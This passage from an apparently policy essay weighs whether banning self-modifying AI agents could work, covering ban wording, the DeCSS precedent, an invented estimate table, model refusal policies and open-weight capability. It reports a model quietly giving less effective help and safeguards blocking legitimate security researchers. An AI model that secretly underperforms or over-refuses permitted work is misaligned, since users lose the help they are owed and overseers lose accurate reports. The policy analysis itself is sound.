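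The controlled evidence comes from much smaller groups. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested ways of organizing agents that build machine-learning models. Running three agents in parallel produced better work if an outside judge with the true scores picked the best submission. The agents were poor at picking it themselves, so their final submissions were about as good as those produced without parallel runs. The paper concludes that elaborate coordination matters less with today's strongest models, but it does not establish how best to coordinate them.

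Running three agents on one machine shows little about running 300, let alone the 10,000 in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a quickly rewritten coordinating program would keep a large fleet of agents working as well as a mature program does. A fair test would run the same model in each program several times, for days at a time, which would be too expensive for most researchers outside the large AI companies.

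## What a code ban could still achieve

A ban might reduce the number of people who run a self-modifying agent even if a coding model could rebuild the agent perfectly in an afternoon. Some people would obey the law, and others would never think of asking a model for a replacement. The size of the reduction depends on what the law prohibits, who wants the agent, and whether they have a model that can and will write one.

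### Text, function or technique

Legislators who wanted to ban the Darwin Gödel Machine could prohibit its text, meaning the files in the repository and copies of them. They could prohibit its function, meaning any program that edits its own code and keeps the edits that help. Or they could prohibit one of its techniques, such as keeping weak agents in an archive and sometimes building on them, and extend the ban to documents that explain it. Here is how five cases would probably fare:

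| | Ban on the text | Ban on the function | Ban on the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy** | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| **Translation into another programming language** | Unclear | Illegal | Illegal |
| **Rewrite from a specification** | Probably legal | Illegal | Illegal if it uses the archive |
| **The specification alone** | Legal | Probably legal | Illegal if it explains the archive |
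| **Independent invention** | Legal | Illegal | Illegal only if the inventor also thought of the archive |

It is unclear whether a code ban would cover a translation into another programming language, because the translation may follow the original step by step while sharing hardly any text with it. Copyright law has the same difficulty. Anthropic's takedown notices after the Claude Code leak concerned direct copies in the original TypeScript, while a Python rewrite called claw-code stayed online. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, suspects that claw-code is legally a derivative of the original, but no court has decided the question. A code ban wouldn't have to follow copyright law, but its drafters would still have to decide how similar to the original a program must be to be banned.

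The possibility of rewriting banned code from a specification matters most to the futility argument, because if that is legal, even people who obey the ban can have code that does the same thing. Banning the function itself would solve that problem, but it is hard to define the function in a way that covers the Darwin Gödel Machine without covering ordinary coding agents.

A ban might start by covering any agent that can change its own code. That includes every coding agent that can edit files, because its scaffold is also a set of files. The owner of mini-SWE-agent, for example, only has to give it its own repository to work on. Zhou and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the agent must also keep the change for later tasks.

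A law could adopt that condition and cover only agents that retain the changes they make to themselves. It would then not cover mini-SWE-agent unless somebody used it this way. But it might cover Claude Code, because Claude Code writes much of its own later versions, with human review, according to Roesner and Kohno's *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026). If the law counted saved notes as part of the agent, it might also cover an assistant that records how to run a project's tests and reads the note the next day.

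An exception for changes that a person has reviewed would let Anthropic continue its current work, but it would also exempt anyone who simply clicks "approve" on every change. Lawmakers could instead limit the ban to agents that test each edit before keeping it, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Live-SWE-agent, which starts using its new tools immediately, might then be legal even though it has less protection against bad edits.

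A ban on building on weak agents would not affect most coding agents, but it would also miss some self-modifying ones, such as the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which always built on its best version so far. If the ban extended to explanations of the technique, it would make a published research paper illegal, which would raise serious free-speech problems in the United States.

### The DVD program that became a haiku

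American courts have already dealt with a banned program that people kept rewriting. DeCSS, released in 1999, removed the encryption from DVDs, letting people play or copy them without an approved player. Film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits distributing technology designed mainly to get around copy protection. In 2000 a federal court in New York barred Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, from posting the program, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma cite this history in *Untangling AI Openness* as an example of government attempts to prohibit code.

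Opponents of the case responded by restating DeCSS in forms that were harder to call software, and the program remained easy to find. They printed it on T-shirts, turned it into a long series of haiku, and found a prime number that encoded it.

The appeals court accepted that computer code is a form of speech, but it upheld the order because the order targeted what DeCSS did when run, not the ideas it expressed. That reasoning supports banning code by what it does. Such a ban would also cover a translation of DeCSS into another programming language, because the translation would decrypt DVDs just as well.

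In 2001 a programmer had to turn the haiku back into code before it could decrypt anything, so it was fairly easy to distinguish a description from a working program. Coding models have made that distinction harder to defend. One of them turned Monperrus's 926-word specification into a working agent after a one-line instruction, and a government could now argue that a specification is nearly as functional as code. If a court agreed, the ban would be harder to evade, but officials could also suppress ordinary technical writing.

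The function of DeCSS was also much easier to define. Nobel and colleagues note that past efforts to ban code targeted narrow categories, such as strong encryption and DVD decryption, and that open-source software as a whole was never close to being outlawed. Few programs can decrypt DVDs unless they were written to do so, but any capable coding agent can edit its own files, so a court applying the same reasoning to self-modifying agents would have to consider far more legitimate programs.

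### Estimating the effect

Even a leaky ban would stop some people and slow others down. To see how this adds up, divide the people who would otherwise run the agent during the next year into groups. For each group, let s be its share of all users, p the chance that the ban stops a member completely, and d the delay for the members it doesn't stop, as a fraction of the year. The share of the year's use that the ban prevents is then

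R = Σ s × [p + (1 − p) × d]

with one term for each group. The figures in the next table are invented. They describe a ban on the function with serious penalties.

| Group | s | p | d | Use prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding firms and universities | 50% | 90% | 20% | 46.0% |
| Unskilled users | 40% | 50% | 10% | 22.0% |
| Determined groups | 10% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% |
| **Total** | 100% | | | **68.4%** |

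On these figures the ban prevents about two-thirds of use, although it does almost nothing about the determined groups.

If the law banned only the text of the code, firms could lawfully ask a model for a replacement. Suppose this ban stopped 10 percent of the firms and universities and delayed the rest by two weeks. Suppose it also stopped 20 percent of the unskilled users, and delayed the remaining unskilled users and all the determined groups by a week. The total would fall to about 16 percent. So the wording of the law could matter more than the quality of the coding models.

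The calculation also depends on what people are worried about. Counting users gives a graduate student and a criminal gang equal weight. If determined groups accounted for 90 percent of the expected harm and the other two groups for 5 percent each, those shares would replace s in the formula, and the ban on the function would prevent only about 11 percent of the harm. But if the main worry is an accident, in which a self-improving agent does damage its owner never intended, good intentions protect less. The shares should then reflect how many agents each group runs and with how much computing power, and firms might have a much larger share than gangs.

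#### Who would stop

Firms and universities have the most to lose by breaking the law. They have lawyers, insurers and funders, and their researchers want to publish. A ban on the code's function would probably end most open work on self-modifying agents in the countries that adopted it.

Some of that work makes the agents safer. Roesner and Kohno tested three self-modifying agents for a security weakness and looked for ways to reduce it. They chose those three partly because their code was public. A ban with no research exception would stop studies like this one while leaving the weakness in any copies people kept using. The sum above counts every prevented use as a success, so it would overstate the ban's benefit.

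The unskilled users in the table are people who could follow the installation instructions on GitHub but couldn't write the program. A few years ago, removing the repository would have stopped nearly all of them. But *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports that users of the coding platform Replit now build entire products without writing code, by making one request after another to an agent. The remaining obstacle is knowing what to ask for. Someone who had used the banned agent, or read about it, would know enough to start, but someone who would only have come across it on GitHub might never think to build it. The invented figure of 50 percent could therefore be much too high or much too low.

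Determined groups, such as criminal organizations and foreign governments, can copy the files before the ban, get them from abroad or pay a programmer to rewrite them. For these groups, the ban matters only if it also makes a suitable model hard to get.

### Whether the model would refuse

The futility argument's fourth premise is that the people a ban is meant to stop have access to a model that can rebuild the agent. This premise would be false for many of them if hosted models refused to help and open-weight models weren't capable enough to rebuild it.

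Hosted models have helped to build and run self-modifying agents in several published experiments. In the most recent example, Roesner and Kohno used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to power Hyperagents and had Claude Code write all of their test tasks. These experiments show that some leading models have done this work without special permission from a regulator. Researchers seldom report the requests that a model refused, so it is unclear whether every provider would always allow such work.

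The closest thing to a refusal policy came with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing leading language models, such as building software for the first stage of training, building systems that spread training over many machines, and designing AI chips. It did so because recent models could speed up their own development, which is close to the concern behind a ban on self-modifying agents.

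None of those examples is a scaffold. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. A rule that covered every request to build or improve an agent would probably affect much more, because such requests are now everyday programming work.

At first, Fable 5 would have given less effective help without telling the user. After researchers objected strongly, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible. According to an announcement that Willison quotes, flagged requests would then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see this each time. Opus 4.8 also wrote Roesner and Kohno's test tasks. So even a user whose request to write an agent triggered the limits would have got help from a model that could probably write a simple one.

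Anthropic's terms also don't clearly prevent someone from writing a scaffold to run with Claude. The system card notes that they forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but writing a scaffold isn't developing a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies additional guidelines to agentic use, as it does to customer-facing chatbots and products for children.

Congress could go further and require providers to refuse requests to rebuild a banned agent. A provider could easily recognize a request that named the Darwin Gödel Machine. But a request for a program that edits a folder of code, runs tests and keeps the better version would look like any other software job, and blocking all such requests would annoy many legitimate customers. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports a similar problem in security research, where Claude's safeguards blocked researchers looking for software flaws, sometimes rejecting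 an innocent follow-up because of something earlier in the conversation. The article quotes Tim Becker, who argued that serious attackers use models they host themselves anyway.

### How good the open-weight models are

If hosted models did refuse, everyone else would depend on open-weight models, which are still much worse at rebuilding whole programs. In Vals AI's November results on ProgramBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 completely rebuilt four and three of the 200 programs, compared with 38 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3 did match GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's hosted models. Its score was low even though it ran for an average of five hours and 42 minutes per program, close to the six-hour limit, and cost about $70 each time.

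Catasta's benchmark shows a similar gap on a different kind of work. Models build 17 web products based on well-known software by handling 241 feature requests. A build succeeds only if the finished product passes every test plan. The three strongest of the nine models delivered a fully working product in at most 65 percent of builds, and no open-weight model delivered one.

Both tests demand far more exactness than a usable agent needs. Roesner and Kohno provide more relevant evidence. To save money, they replaced the Darwin Gödel Machine's hosted models with two open-weight ones, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Both could handle the step in which the agent edits its own code. Weaker models, such as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, produced broken edits.

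A model that can read an agent's code and make a working change can probably also write a simple agent from a good description, though the tasks differ. Roesner and Kohno altered one of the system's prompts and used small sets of tasks, so their results don't show that open-weight models could repeat the original rise from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench.

The better open-weight coding models are already widespread. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Users can switch off any filter that comes with an open-weight model, and with enough retraining they can remove refusals built into the weights.

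However, many people who use these models depend on a company to run them. Roesner and Kohno ran theirs through Ollama Cloud, a service that runs open-weight models on its own servers, because models of this size need more hardware than most people own. A government could order such services to block certain requests. The services would have the same difficulty recognizing those requests, and users could move to rented machines or a service abroad.

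The fourth premise is true today for almost anyone who can pay for a hosted model. For people limited to open-weight models, it is probably true of a simple self-modifying agent and doubtful for a complicated one. Their options are likely to improve quickly. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that leading open-weight models are six to 12 months behind the best closed ones, while Nobel and colleagues cite an average of about three months. Catasta found that one family of models went from completing 3 percent of the public web products to 53 percent in three releases. If refusals by hosted models were the only barrier, it would probably hold for months, and perhaps a year or two for the more complicated agents.

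### Regulating models or companies instead

Since a scaffold needs a model, lawmakers might prefer to regulate the model. The usual method is to set a threshold for the computation used in training, as the Sanders–Casar bill would. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such thresholds are already poor guides to what a system can do. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below that threshold.

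Self-improvement makes the threshold even harder to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a regulated model that discovers a more efficient design for AI models, which its developer uses to train a successor with less computation than the threshold. It is unclear whether the law should cover the successor because a regulated model helped to invent it, or whether it should matter that people or unregulated models did part of the work. A law could settle these questions, but companies could dispute each answer or design around it.

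Lawmakers could instead name the dangerous abilities, as the Sanders–Casar bill does with its list of precursor traits. But according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities or disclose them. Either kind of rule would come too late for models whose weights are already public.

The paper proposes regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI. Under its sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a year on general-purpose AI research and development. By its estimate, five to ten firms in the United States will be at the frontier. The requirements could range from regular disclosures to something like the constant inspection of nuclear power plants, and the paper doesn't recommend one over the other.

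This approach suits self-modifying agents better than a code ban in at least one way. An agent that edits its own scaffold may produce dozens of versions in a week, and if a rule applied to each new system, someone would have to decide which edits created a new system. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company would instead report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems. Its reports would have to cover its private scaffolds, which a ban on public code would not affect. The rules could also cover things that are neither models nor scaffolds, such as how well a company protects an important algorithm from theft.

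A company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one's spending below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this because the law already treats related companies as one in banking and bankruptcy cases. They also think the split would be noticed, because so few firms are large enough to need it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident about what happens if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. A hobbyist who spends a few hundred dollars on a self-modifying agent is far below the $1 billion line, and so is a criminal gang. They admit that they have no very good answer for these users. They consider strict rules on possessing and using sufficiently powerful models, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. A code ban would intrude less on people's lives,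 but it would have much the same trouble stopping anyone willing to break the law or move abroad. If dangerous capabilities do spread this far, they favor investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack with AI, which would help whether the attacker used a banned agent, a rewrite of one or something entirely new.
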